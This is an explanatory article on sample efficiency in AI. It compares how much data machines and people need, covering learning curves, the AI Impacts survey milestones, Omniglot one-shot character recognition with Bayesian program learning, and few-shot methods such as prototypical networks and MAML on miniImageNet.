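# Sample efficiency in AI: learning from few examples, and how much data machines need compared with people

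## What sample efficiency means and which milestones test it

Sample efficiency describes how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A learner that recognises a new kind of animal after one photograph is more sample-efficient at that task than one that needs a thousand. The learner may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the data may be labelled pictures, minutes of play, sentences or demonstrations of a movement. The term is used in machine learning, where programs improve by adjusting to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

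Sample efficiency matters in practice because large collections of examples do not exist for every task. In *Rapid Learning in Machines*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, Haugh, Langley and Shapiro (2021) give the examples of rare diseases, which produce few cases, and scientific experiments that are too expensive to repeat many times. Sample efficiency also matters for understanding how today's machines learn. Most of them are deep neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units, which learn by changing the strength of the connections a little at a time. People often seem to learn the same things from far fewer examples.

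### Why the gap is not one number

A statement that one learner "needs a hundred times more data" than another generally holds only at one level of performance. Suppose that after N examples learner A has an error rate of N^-0.5 (one divided by the square root of N) and learner B has an error rate of N^-0.25 (one divided by the fourth root). To reach a target error rate e, A needs e^-2 examples and B needs e^-4, so the ratio between them is e^-2, which grows as the target error rate falls.

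| Target error | Examples A needs | Examples B needs | B's need as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 20% | 25 | 625 | 25 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 400 | 160,000 | 400 |

Each halving of the target error quadruples the ratio of the data B needs to the data A needs. An experimenter who stopped at 50% error would correctly report a small gap, and one who stopped at 5% would correctly report a very large one. A single ratio describes the gap only when the two curves have the same shape. If B's error were 2N^-0.5, with the same exponent as A's but a larger constant, B would need four times as much data as A at every error level.

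The comparison between A and B changes again if the experimenter fixes the data budget (the amount of task data a learner may use) and measures errors. With 100 examples each, A errs 10% of the time and B about 32%. Their error rates therefore differ about threefold at this budget, even though the amounts of data they need to reach a certain error rate differ a hundredfold.

For this reason Haugh and colleagues recommend that researchers publish learning curves, which plot performance against the number of examples, rather than a score for one training set of arbitrary size. A curve shows where the learner starts, how fast it improves and the performance level at which more data stop helping. Two curves can cross when one method learns quickly at first but levels off below a slower method. Haugh and colleagues object on the same grounds to the popular terms "one-shot" and "few-shot" learning,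 which mean learning from one or a few examples of each class. The terms describe how much training the learner received, not how well it then performed. A program that stores each example and gives every new item the label of the most similar stored one learns something from a single example, but it will be accurate only on the easiest tasks.

The Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between moving ice floes, provides a real learning curve. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) compared a professional gamer, who had about two hours of practice, with versions of the deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error which moves earn points. One improved version reached less than 3.5% of the gamer's score after two hours of play, about 19% after 116 hours, about 46% after 231 hours and 83%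 by the end of training. One can say how much play the program needed to reach half the gamer's score, but not how much it would have needed to equal the gamer, because it never did.

### Which data to count

A learning curve also needs a starting point, and most disputes about sample efficiency are about where to put it. In the usual example, a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas developers train self-driving systems for years on billions of miles of data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this comparison is unfair because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving, and watching other people, while the network often starts from random settings.

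Pretraining is training on a large general body of data before the learner meets the task of interest. Adaptation is what the system learns about the new task afterwards, whether by changing its connections or simply by reading examples. How efficient a system seems can depend on whether we count the pretraining data. A language model (a network trained to predict text) that picks up a new task from five worked examples is highly efficient if we count only those examples, but highly inefficient if we include the trillions of words that came before. The amount of adaptation data matters to someone who already has the trained model and wants to put it to a new use. To judge whether the machine's way of learning is as good as a child's, we have to count pretraining too, for both the machine and the child.

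Counting life experience on both sides does not settle the disagreement. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the essay discusses, replied that he accepts the point about life experience, but claims that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The essay's author guessed, with about 60% confidence, that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing algorithm could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience. That is much more driving than a learner gets, though much less than an 18-year-old's total experience of the world. Both positions are conjectures about systems that nobody has built.

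A learner's prior is whatever it brings to a task before seeing any of the task's data. The prior may come from engineers, evolution or the learner's earlier experience. It can reduce the data a learner needs by ruling out explanations in advance. A learner that starts with 1,024 equally likely explanations, and can at best rule out half of them with each yes-or-no observation, needs at least ten observations to find the right one. If its prior has already cut the candidates to four, two observations may be enough. But if the prior excludes the true explanation, no amount of data will let the learner find it. Lake and colleagues give infants as an example of useful priors. By about two months, babies expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another, and a child with those expectations doesn't have to relearn them for each new toy or game.

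In image recognition, pretraining often supplies the prior as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. A network first trains on many labelled classes until it places pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. It then converts one picture of a class it has never seen into a list and stores it. To decide whether a second picture shows the same thing, the program converts that picture too and measures the distance between the lists. This storing and comparing is the crude method that Haugh and colleagues describe. The harder part is learning which differences between pictures matter, and that happens during pretraining.

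Researchers commonly measure how well a system learns from few examples with an N-way K-shot test. The learner sees K labelled examples of each of N new classes and must then sort further examples among those classes. In a 5-way 1-shot test, it sees one picture of each of five unfamiliar things and must then decide which of the five each later picture shows. Random guessing would average 20% on this test and 5% on one with 20 classes, so results from tests with different values of N are not directly comparable. The test is also easier than recognizing things in everyday life, because the learner chooses from a short list that always includes the right answer, while a person who glimpses an animal by a river has no such list.

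### The survey milestones

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI repeatedly since 2016, asking AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the questions, covering the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, the following six test sample efficiency by restricting what the system may learn from.

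| Task | Task data allowed | Level to reach | Other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a new object | One labelled image | A typical person, in real scenes and varied settings | Labelled images of other objects allowed |
| Group images of unseen objects into classes | No labelled images of the new classes | Correct grouping, for classes like those of a standard photograph collection | A similar labelled set with entirely different classes |
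| Play Atari games | 20 minutes of play | Better than human novices on half the games | No game-specific knowledge |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game | Less than 10 minutes of play | About as well as a human novice | Other games allowed |
| Play Go | As many games as the best players have played | Defeat the best players | Not specified |
| Translate a newly discovered language into English | One document in both languages | A team of human experts | Not specified |

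In the survey's example of the object task, a system sees one image of a platypus and must then recognise platypuses in nature photographs. For Go, the survey gives rough figures of 50,000 games that Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, had probably played in his life, and perhaps a hundred million that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had played against itself. In the translation task, every word of the text also appears in the bilingual document, which makes the task easier, but the language is a difficult one. Another question, about translating speech in a new language, allows unlimited films with subtitles in that language, so it limits the kind of data rather than the amount.

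Each of these questions sets both a training budget and a performance standard, so it tests a single point on a learning curve. The standards differ widely. The Atari system gets twenty minutes of play and only has to beat novices on half the games, whereas the Go system gets as many games as a professional plays in a lifetime and has to beat professionals. Passing one test therefore implies little about whether a system would pass another.

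The conditions in the table's last column are harder to apply than they might have seemed in 2016. The platypus task allows any pretraining that contains no platypuses, but pictures collected from across the internet very likely include many. "No game-specific knowledge" is similarly hard to apply to a language model trained on players' guides to Frostbite. Where the survey doesn't specify a condition, as with Go, a judge has to decide whether a system that trained on other board games first has stayed within the data limit.

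Grace and colleagues also call a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has done it, and if no laboratory has tried a milestone, the lack of a published success is only weak evidence that it is infeasible. In 2023, researchers gave about 250 estimates for each task, and the dates they gave are mainly useful for forecasting.

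### Where "hundreds of examples" comes from

The platypus question's summary of the state of the art is that deep networks "often need hundreds of examples" to learn to classify. A footnote credits this to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* and dates the paper to 2015, but it is from 2016. Lake and colleagues call neural networks "notoriously data hungry" in the paper. They observe that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, provides hundreds or thousands of examples of each class, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, provides 6,000 of each digit.

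Those figures are training-set sizes, so they show how much data researchers gave their networks, not how much the networks needed to reach a given accuracy. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) did make a claim about need in an earlier paper, *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, which may be where the footnote's date comes from. They wrote that machine learning algorithms typically require tens or hundreds of examples to match the accuracy that people reach after one. In 2013 they had put the number at hundreds or thousands. The survey's phrase is best read as a fair summary of the period rather than a measurement.

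Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has made the same complaint, pointing out that a child can learn to recognise a cow without hearing the word thousands of times. But labels are a small part of what a child takes in. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* relays an observation by Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a baby may see around a billion images in its first two years, of which adults point out and name only a tiny proportion. If the baby is awake twelve hours a day, that is about 30 images a second, roughly the frame rate of video, so most of them must be nearly identical to the one before. Even allowing for this repetition, a child who learns "cow" after hearing it a few times has already had a long pretraining in what objects look like.

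Lake and colleagues limit their claim that people learn faster than machines to the kinds of concepts that children learn as word meanings. They note that people are slow to learn ideas such as logarithms and gravity, and that machines already learn better than people from financial or weather data.

In 2015 and 2016, image classifiers were good at recognising what they had seen many times. On handwritten digits, the best networks had an error rate of 0.2%, very close to that of people. The main ImageNet competition supplied 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, or about 1,200 per class. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* reports that people given five guesses miss the right label on 5.1% of the competition's images, and Lake and colleagues judged that networks were close to human-level performance. The networks were not comparably good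 at recognising a class they had seen only once. The survey's footnotes cite early attempts at this from 2015 and 2016, but the questionnaire sent to researchers in October 2023 still included the sentence beginning "Currently". Later sections show how much of that sentence was out of date, starting with handwritten characters, where researchers first gave people and programs the same one-example task.

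## Handwritten characters seen once: recognising and drawing them

The shared task came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters that Lake and colleagues published with their 2015 paper in *Science*. Omniglot has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets but only 20 drawings of each character, far fewer than MNIST has of each digit. Each alphabet has between 14 and 55 characters, according to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019), and each character's 20 drawings are by different people.

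Lake and colleagues took the printed alphabets from omniglot.com, an online encyclopedia of writing systems. Some are in everyday use, such as Greek, Hebrew and Korean, and others come from television shows and video games. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, copied the characters with a mouse or trackpad. The drawing page recorded the cursor's position over time, so each image comes with the order and direction of its strokes.

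In the standard setup, a program may pretrain on the 964 characters in 30 "background" alphabets before being tested on characters from the other 20 alphabets. In the 20-way, one-shot test, the program sees one drawing of a new character, then must pick the match from drawings of 20 different characters from the same alphabet in another person's handwriting. Characters from one alphabet often resemble each other, so the program can't rely on general style.

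Lake and colleagues built 40 such trials for each of ten alphabets. Forty people each did one trial per alphabet, and 18 of their 400 answers (4.5%) were wrong. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum note in their 2019 progress report, *The Omniglot challenge*, that the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so people can probably do somewhat better.

### A character as a drawing program

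The 2015 paper also introduced a model, Bayesian program learning (BPL), that does this task about as well as people. BPL represents a character as a short program for drawing it with a pen. It is called Bayesian because it chooses between programs by combining how plausible each one was before the image was seen with how well each one explains the image.

A program has parts, sub-parts and relations. A part is a stroke, which lasts from when the pen touches the page until it lifts. A sub-part is a simpler movement within a stroke, between two brief pauses of the pen. A relation specifies whether a stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of it. The program for a capital T, for example, could have two strokes, a horizontal bar and a vertical line that begins partway along the bar.

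BPL learns what characters are usually like from the images and pen records of the background alphabets. The researchers cut the recorded pen paths at the pauses, which gave about 55,000 short movements, and used an algorithm to group these into 1,250 types. They also estimated how many strokes characters tend to have, which movements tend to follow each other, where on the page people start, and how much two drawings of the same character differ. They found that about half of all strokes begin somewhere along an earlier one.

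BPL can use these statistics to generate a new character. It randomly picks the number of strokes, following the frequencies in the background set, then builds each stroke from movements in the library and gives it a relation to the strokes before it. The result is a *type*, a general program for the character. To produce a single drawing, or *token*, the model runs the program with random wobble in the pen's path, shifts and rescales the result slightly, and renders it in ink.

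Write ψ for the type, θ_m for the pen movements behind the m-th drawing, and I_m for the image they leave. For M drawings of one character, the joint probability is:

P(ψ, θ_1, …, θ_M, I_1, …, I_M) = P(ψ) × ∏ P(θ_m | ψ) × P(I_m | θ_m)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the two terms after it for every drawing from 1 to M. P(ψ) is the probability of the program before the model receives any image of the character. P(θ_m | ψ) is the probability that someone following the program would move the pen in this particular way, and P(I_m | θ_m) is the probability that this movement would produce exactly these black and white pixels. Each drawing depends on the program but not directly on the other drawings, so one drawing can help the model recognise another only through the program they share.

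The program's own probability breaks down further. If it has k strokes S_1 to S_k with relations R_1 to R_k, then:

P(ψ) = P(k) × ∏ P(S_i) × P(R_i | S_1, …, S_{i−1})

BPL calculates the probability of a character by taking the probability that it has k strokes and multiplying it, for each stroke, by the probability of the stroke's shape and the probability of its position given the earlier strokes. BPL can therefore assign a probability to any new character that someone could draw with strokes.

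### From one image to a program, and from the program to a second image

At test time BPL gets only an image, so it has to work backwards to the pen movements. The number of possible programs is far too large to check them all. Lake and colleagues describe a search in four steps:

1. The model thins the ink until every line is one pixel wide. This leaves a skeleton of lines and junctions.
2. A simulated pen traces the skeleton at random until it has covered every line. At a junction it usually carries straight on. The model repeats this until it has 150 ways of drawing the character, or 100 different strokes.
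3. It divides the strokes into movements, matches these to the library and keeps the drawings to which the background statistics give the highest probability.
4. It adjusts the curves of the remaining candidates until their ink fits the original image, and tries other stroke orders and directions.

The second step favours carrying straight on by making the probability of each option proportional to exp(−λ × angle), where the angle is how sharply the pen would have to turn and λ is a constant that the model varies between walks. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees, and going back over a line counts as a turn of 90 degrees. If λ were 0.05 per degree, carrying straight on would be about nine times as likely as lifting the pen. The search therefore starts from a hand-coded assumption about how people draw.

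For the recognition test, BPL keeps the five best programs for the example image. To score a second image, it holds each program fixed and refits only what may vary from one drawing to the next, such as the wobble of the lines. Leaving out an average over small variations of each program, the score is:

P(I_2 | I_1) ≈ Σ w_i × max over θ of [P(I_2 | θ) × P(θ | ψ_i)]

Here w_i is the weight of the i-th program, which reflects how well it accounted for the first image, and Σ sums the results for the five programs. A program can score badly on a second image because its ink doesn't cover the right pixels, or because it covers them only if the pen moves in a way that the program makes very unlikely. Suppose the first image is a T and the second is a plus sign. In the T program, the vertical line begins on the bar. The model could leave the top of the plus sign uncovered or stretch the program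 until it fits, and either would lower the score.

BPL's scores are logarithms, so a score closer to zero means a better match. In an example from the 2015 paper, the matching drawing scored −646, while drawings of two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794. The model also repeats the calculation in the other direction, fitting programs for the second image to the first. By Bayes's theorem, both directions would rank the candidates identically if the calculations were exact. But the search is approximate, and combining the two directions worked better in pilot tests.

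### Error rates

Lake and colleagues compared BPL with people, several neural networks and a simple method that measures how far apart the ink is in two images. Because few people know 30 alphabets, they also retrained BPL and the plain network on two smaller background sets of five alphabets each.

| Learner | Errors after 30 background alphabets | Errors after 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
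| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| People | 4.5% | |
| Siamese network | 8.0% | |
| Plain convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | |
| Distance between ink, no training | 38.8% | |

BPL's small advantage over people, 13 errors against 18 on 400 trials, means little. Its advantage over the plain network, which made 54 errors, is much larger and grows when both have less background data. Cutting the background from 30 alphabets to five raised BPL's error rate by about one percentage point and the network's by about ten. Lake and colleagues had already reported a human-level error rate for an earlier version of the model in their 2013 paper, *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*.

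The plain network is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It learned to sort background drawings into their 964 characters. The researchers then discarded its final labels and used the 3,000 numbers from the layer below as an embedding to compare the example with the candidates. The training did not require the embedding to compare characters outside the 964 well.

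### How a Siamese network learns similarity

Gregory Koch, Richard Zemel and Ruslan Salakhutdinov trained a network directly on comparison. Kricheli (2021), in a seminar presentation of their paper *Siamese Neural Networks for One-shot Image Recognition*, sets out the method. A Siamese network consists of two copies of one network with identical connection strengths. Each copy turns one image into a list of numbers, and a final unit turns the differences between the lists into a probability p that the images show the same character:

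p = σ(Σ α_j × |h_1j − h_2j|)

Here h_1j and h_2j are the j-th numbers in the two lists, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The weights α_j are also learned. A strongly negative weight makes a difference count heavily against a match, while a weight near zero makes the network ignore the difference, which is appropriate when it only reflects two people's handwriting.

The training data are pairs of drawings, labelled y = 1 if both show the same character and y = 0 if they don't. For each pair, training reduces the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the network's output. If two drawings match and the network outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it outputs 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and training changes the connections more. The background set has only 20 drawings per character, but pairing them can produce about 186 million training examples, of which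 about 183,000 show the same character twice.

Koch and colleagues used up to 150,000 pairs and made eight distorted copies of each, with small random rotations, shears, shifts and changes of size, bringing the total to 1.35 million. In the one-shot test, the network compares the new drawing with each of the 20 candidates and picks the one with the highest p, without changing its connections for the new alphabet. Learning similarity from pairs is older than Omniglot. Researchers used Siamese networks to check signatures in the early 1990s, and Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun trained a similarity measure for faces by making distances small for two pictures of one person and large for pictures of different people.

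The Siamese network had an error rate of 8.0%, lower than the plain network's but almost twice that of people. Its developers also had ten more alphabets for choosing its settings, so it used more data than BPL in that respect. Kricheli reports that the network was 70% accurate on the ten MNIST digits, which it had not trained on, when given one example of each. Guessing would give 10%, so much of what it had learned carried over.

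### Drawing a character after seeing it once

A person who has seen a new character can usually both recognise and draw it. The Siamese network can't draw, because it outputs only the probability that two images match. BPL is a generative model, meaning it can produce new examples, and it draws with the same programs it uses for recognition. It infers ten programs from the example image, picks one, and runs it with new random variation.

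The researchers had to adjust one step in this procedure by hand. With the weights that BPL calculated, it would have picked the best program nearly every time. They replaced those weights with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, so that BPL picks the best program only about a third of the time. Some of the variety in BPL's drawings therefore comes from its designers' choice of weights.

Lake and colleagues judged the drawings with "visual Turing tests". In the main one, a judge saw a character and two grids of nine new drawings of it, one by nine people and one by BPL, and decided which grid came from the computer. If judges are right half the time, they can't tell the difference. Other tests used films of the characters being drawn, or asked people and BPL to make up a character, either in the style of a foreign alphabet or with no examples to follow.

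| What people and BPL produced | Judges' average accuracy | Judges reliably better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| New drawings of a given character | 52% | 3 of 48 |
| The same, as films of the drawing | 59% | 6 of 30 |
| New characters for a given alphabet | 49% | 8 of 35 |
| New characters with no alphabet given | 51% | 2 of 25 |

The main result holds up fairly well, because the judges had feedback after every ten trials and other groups of judges could spot weakened versions of BPL. Those groups were right 80% of the time when the model allowed too much variation between drawings, and 65% of the time when it had to draw each character as one continuous curve. BPL did worst in the films, where judges were right 59% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 71% when the researchers randomised the order and direction of the strokes, so BPL's usual order must have been fairly natural, though not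 entirely so.

The researchers also asked people to draw with a mouse or trackpad, gave them only three seconds for each invented character, and rendered every line in the same ink. These limits kept judges from identifying the computer by irrelevant details, but they also removed much of the skill a person might have shown with a pen. The tests therefore show that BPL's characters can pass for people's hurried drawings with a mouse or trackpad.

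The result for new characters in a given alphabet is weaker than 49% suggests. In one control condition, Lake and colleagues matched BPL's characters with the wrong alphabets, and the judges' accuracy was again 49%, so the judges can't have been testing whether the characters fitted the alphabet's style. They did care about novelty, since 68% of the time they spotted a program that merely redrew the given characters. Nine of the 31 judges in the wrong-alphabet condition later mentioned style, but five expected the computer to stay closer to the examples and four expected the opposite. Those who guessed the right direction were correct 66% of the time and the others 43%. Average accuracy can therefore be near 50% even when some judges see a difference, because they may misinterpret it. Lake and colleagues cite a separate experiment, on assigning characters to alphabets, as better evidence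 that BPL captures style about as well as people do.

Researchers soon tried the drawing task with neural networks that used no pen records. In *One-Shot Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Rezende, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) used a sequential generative model, which builds up an image over a series of steps. Given one image of a new character, it produces variants by drawing new random numbers at each step. The steps need not correspond to pen strokes, and the model has to learn what it uses about handwriting from its background images. The paper therefore distinguishes a weak test, with new characters from familiar alphabets, from a strong one, with entirely new alphabets, and reports results on the strong test for models trained on different amounts of data.

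Rezende and colleagues say that their model performs one-shot inference, not one-shot learning, because seeing a new character doesn't change the model. By that standard, the Siamese network doesn't learn a new character either. Both systems adapt to the character when given an example, but neither retains anything afterwards unless someone stores the example.

In 2019, Lake and colleagues judged that some drawings by networks of this kind were convincing, but that others varied too much to count as the same character. They thought that drawings by the recursive cortical network, a model with more built-in structure, varied too little compared with people's. Nobody had tested these drawings on human judges, but Lake and colleagues doubted that the drawings would pass.

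A useful measure of drawing has to include both recognisability and diversity, because a model can achieve the first by copying its example exactly and the second by scribbling. Victor Boutin and colleagues score the two separately. In *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) they applied this method to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. They concluded that these models had begun to close the gap with people, but that the models' drawings were still less original and less recognisable than people's.

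### Why researchers disagree about whether the test is solved

Many papers after 2015 reported error rates on Omniglot below the human 4.5%, most of them on an easier test. In 2016 another group of researchers introduced a version in which the candidates come from different alphabets, so a learner can rule out many of them by style alone. They also enlarged the background set by rotating each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counting every rotation as a new character.

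To find out how much these changes mattered, Lake and colleagues ran one successful method, the prototypical network, on the original test. This network uses meta-learning, meaning it trains on thousands of small one-shot tests made from the background characters.

| Candidates | Background characters | Prototypical network | BPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different alphabets | 4,800, including rotations | 4.0% | |
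| Same alphabet | 3,856, including rotations | 6.0% | |
| Same alphabet | 964 | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| Same alphabet | About 146 (five alphabets) | 30.1% | 4.2% |

The same method matches people in the top row and makes almost seven times as many errors in the bottom row. On the original test with 964 background characters, it did no better than the plain network from 2015. The best neural result Lake and colleagues found under those conditions was the recursive cortical network's 7.3% error rate.

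Networks can nevertheless do the harder same-alphabet task if they have enough varied background data. The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that compares two images by alternating between them, reached an error rate of 1.5% when its training data included both rotated characters and random distortions. Lake and colleagues accept the distortions as a stand-in for people's ability to ignore small changes of shape. They object to the rotations, because most people learn to read and write only one or a few alphabets and never see thousands of extra characters. Their objection is a good reason not to say that the network learns as efficiently as a person, but someone who only needs a working character recogniser can still rotate images to get more training data.

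This difference between the tests also explains why two later papers seem to disagree. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) relays the view that the challenge is unsolved, since networks without heavy use of altered images had not reached the human level on same-alphabet trials. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022), referring to the usual N-way K-shot classification, says that recent methods are almost perfect on Omniglot and that it can hardly drive further progress. It offers a harder replacement made of synthetic printed characters.

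None of these results covers the multimodal models of 2026, which take in images as well as text. Omniglot would also be a poor test for them. Its alphabets come from a public website and its drawings have been online since 2015, so pretraining may well have included both, as with the platypus pictures. A fair one-shot test would need newly invented characters, and even then nobody would know how many alphabets the model had already learned from.

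### Was the knowledge of strokes built in?

An obvious objection to BPL is that its designers solved the hardest part of the problem for it. They built in the assumptions that characters consist of strokes, that strokes begin at, on or apart from other strokes, and that a moving pen leaves ink. They also trained it on recordings of people drawing, while the networks had only the finished images. BPL therefore differed from the networks in both its structure and its training data, so the comparison can't show which difference produced its advantage.

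Lake and colleagues removed or altered parts of BPL to see which mattered, and some of the results support the objection. When they removed what the model had learned about typical strokes, relations and starting positions, its error rate barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.5%. Most of what BPL had learned about the form of characters was therefore unnecessary for recognition. The error rate rose much more, to 11.0%, when they set the amount of variation between drawings three times too large, and to 14.0% when they limited the model to a single curve. BPL had learned the amount of variation from data, but the division of characters into parts was built into its design.

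The small effect of cutting BPL's background to five alphabets supports the same conclusion. The prototypical network, which has no built-in knowledge of strokes, made more errors with 3,856 background characters than BPL did with about 146. BPL's designers had in effect replaced a large amount of data with their understanding of handwriting.

Lake and colleagues acknowledge that their model starts with built-in knowledge. In 2015 they called its causal representations, its account of how pen movements produce images, "prewired", and suggested that a future model might learn them. In 2019 they described its assumptions as ["controversial but so far necessary"]. Their main reply is that people don't start from nothing either. An adult who meets a new alphabet has been drawing since childhood, so a program that has to discover strokes from images alone starts with less knowledge than a person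 does. They want researchers to give a model whatever assumptions they believe people bring to the task, allow it only a few background alphabets, and require it to do all five tasks, from recognition to inventing characters. They also re-released the pen records in an easier format so that networks could learn from them too.

Lake and colleagues add in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that this argument holds whether people are born with such knowledge or acquire it early, because either way they have it well before attempting the task. This is a fair answer to the charge that BPL had an unfair advantage over the people in the experiment, but it doesn't answer critics who want to know how a machine could acquire the knowledge for itself. One published commentary on the paper, by Steven Hansen and colleagues (2017), is titled *Building on prior knowledge without building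 it in*.

*Learning from One and Only One Shot* claims human-level character recognition with no pretraining. Such a system would strengthen the objection, because a learner with no earlier data can get its prior only from its designers.

BPL also depends on people knowing how the images were made. Lake and colleagues suggest that similar programs could represent spoken words, gestures and dance moves, which people also produce by combining a limited set of movements, and they had a prototype for spoken words. They say that tools, vehicles and furniture would need more abstract and complex programs. Even for characters, BPL doesn't explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines or optional elements such as the crossbar that some people put on a 7. A character can be described as a few pen movements, but no one has an equally short description of how fur, posture, light and background combine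 to produce a photograph of an animal.

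## Objects recognised from a single photograph

The survey's platypus question is about recognising an animal from a single photograph. Lake and colleagues wrote short programs for characters, but nobody can write one for how animals look. Researchers instead pretrain a network on labelled pictures of other objects, which Grace and colleagues allow. They want the network to learn an embedding that places two photographs of the same unfamiliar thing close together.

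### Training on many small tests

In ordinary training, a network learns to name labelled pictures from a fixed list of classes. Episodic training instead copies the N-way K-shot test. For each episode, the program picks N classes at random from the training set, takes K pictures of each as examples and sets aside a few more as queries. The network labels the queries by referring to the examples, and the program adjusts the network's connections to reduce the errors. Because the next episode uses other classes, the network improves only by getting better at using examples, not by memorising labels. An episode includes all N classes at once, whereas a Siamese network learns from one pair of pictures at a time.

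Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced episodes of this kind in 2016 with the matching network. It converts every picture into an embedding and classifies the query by a weighted vote, in which each example counts towards its own class. An example's weight is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the examples, where s is the similarity between its embedding and the query's.

The prototypical network, which Jake Snell and colleagues published a year later, averages the embeddings of each class's examples into a single centre, or prototype. To get the probability that a query belongs to a class, it takes exp(−d²), where d is the query's distance from that class's centre, and divides it by the sum of the same quantity over all the classes. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, that the centres of two classes are at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and that the query is at (1, 0). The squared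 distances are 1 and 4, so:

P(first class) = e^−1 / (e^−1 + e^−4) = 1 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 95%

If the first class is correct, the loss, −log P, is about 0.05, and training changes the network little. If the second class is correct, the loss is about 3.05, and training changes the network so that such a query lands nearer the second centre. With one example per class, the centre is that example, so matching and prototypical networks differ mainly in how they measure similarity.

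Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, changes the network itself for every new task. It looks for a starting point θ, a full set of connection strengths, from which a few small corrections are enough. In each episode, the program measures the error L on the examples and takes a step that reduces it:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction of change in the connections that would raise the error fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The program then measures how well the corrected network θ′ labels the queries, and adjusts the original θ to improve that result. The network doesn't have to label anything well at θ, as long as it does after a step or two. At test time, the program takes the same few steps using the examples of the new classes.

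### Accuracy on miniImageNet

The usual test for these methods is miniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 600 photographs of each, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) gives the standard division as 64 classes for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for testing. Under this division, a learner has 38,400 labelled photographs for pretraining.

In the 5-way 1-shot test, where guessing gives 20%, the prototypical network originally scored about 49.4%. This figure is calculated from *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026), which reports 48.28% for a re-run, 1.14 percentage points below the original. The highest figure in the table below comes from *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (Miao, Talavera and colleagues, 2026), which also lists results for earlier methods.

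| Method | Network | One-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, as first published (2017) | Four layers | 49.4% |
| Prototypical network, larger version | 12 million connections | 62.3% |
| Ordinary classifier with a new final layer (2019) | Large | 64.2% |
| Class-aware patch embedding (2023) | 22 million connections | 72.0% |
| Miao and colleagues (2026) | 22 million connections | 77.7% |

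The first two rows use the same rule for comparing pictures, so most of the 13-point difference between them must come from the larger network and its training. The third row comes from *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019), which pretrained a network without episodes to name the training classes, then replaced its final layer with one for the new classes and continued training on the few examples.

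Several studies had begun to suggest that meta-learning contributed less than researchers thought. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues trained a network as an ordinary classifier, froze it, and fitted only a new final layer to the new classes. *Novelty-Prepared Few-Shot Classification* (2020) reproduces their results with five examples per class. With 20 classes to choose from, this simple method was right 50.9% of the time, against 45.0% for the prototypical network and 36.8% for the matching network. When networks trained on miniImageNet had to tell bird species apart, the simple method and the prototypical network tied at 62.0%, and MAML scored 51.3%. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) compares training methods on one small network in eight set-ups. Ordinary classifier training beats both MAML and the prototypical network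 in all eight, though its lead over MAML in one is only a quarter of a point.

Miao and colleagues' own results support this. Without pretraining, their system was right 30.5% of the time. Pretraining on colour images raised this to 69.1%, and adding depth maps, which estimate how far away each part of the picture is, raised it to 73.9%. The components they designed specifically for few-shot recognition then added less than four percentage points in total. Pretraining also went through the 38,400 training photographs 1,000 times, for a total of about 38 million presentations. Because the method needs so much repetition before it can use one example well, it is efficient only in the adaptation stage.

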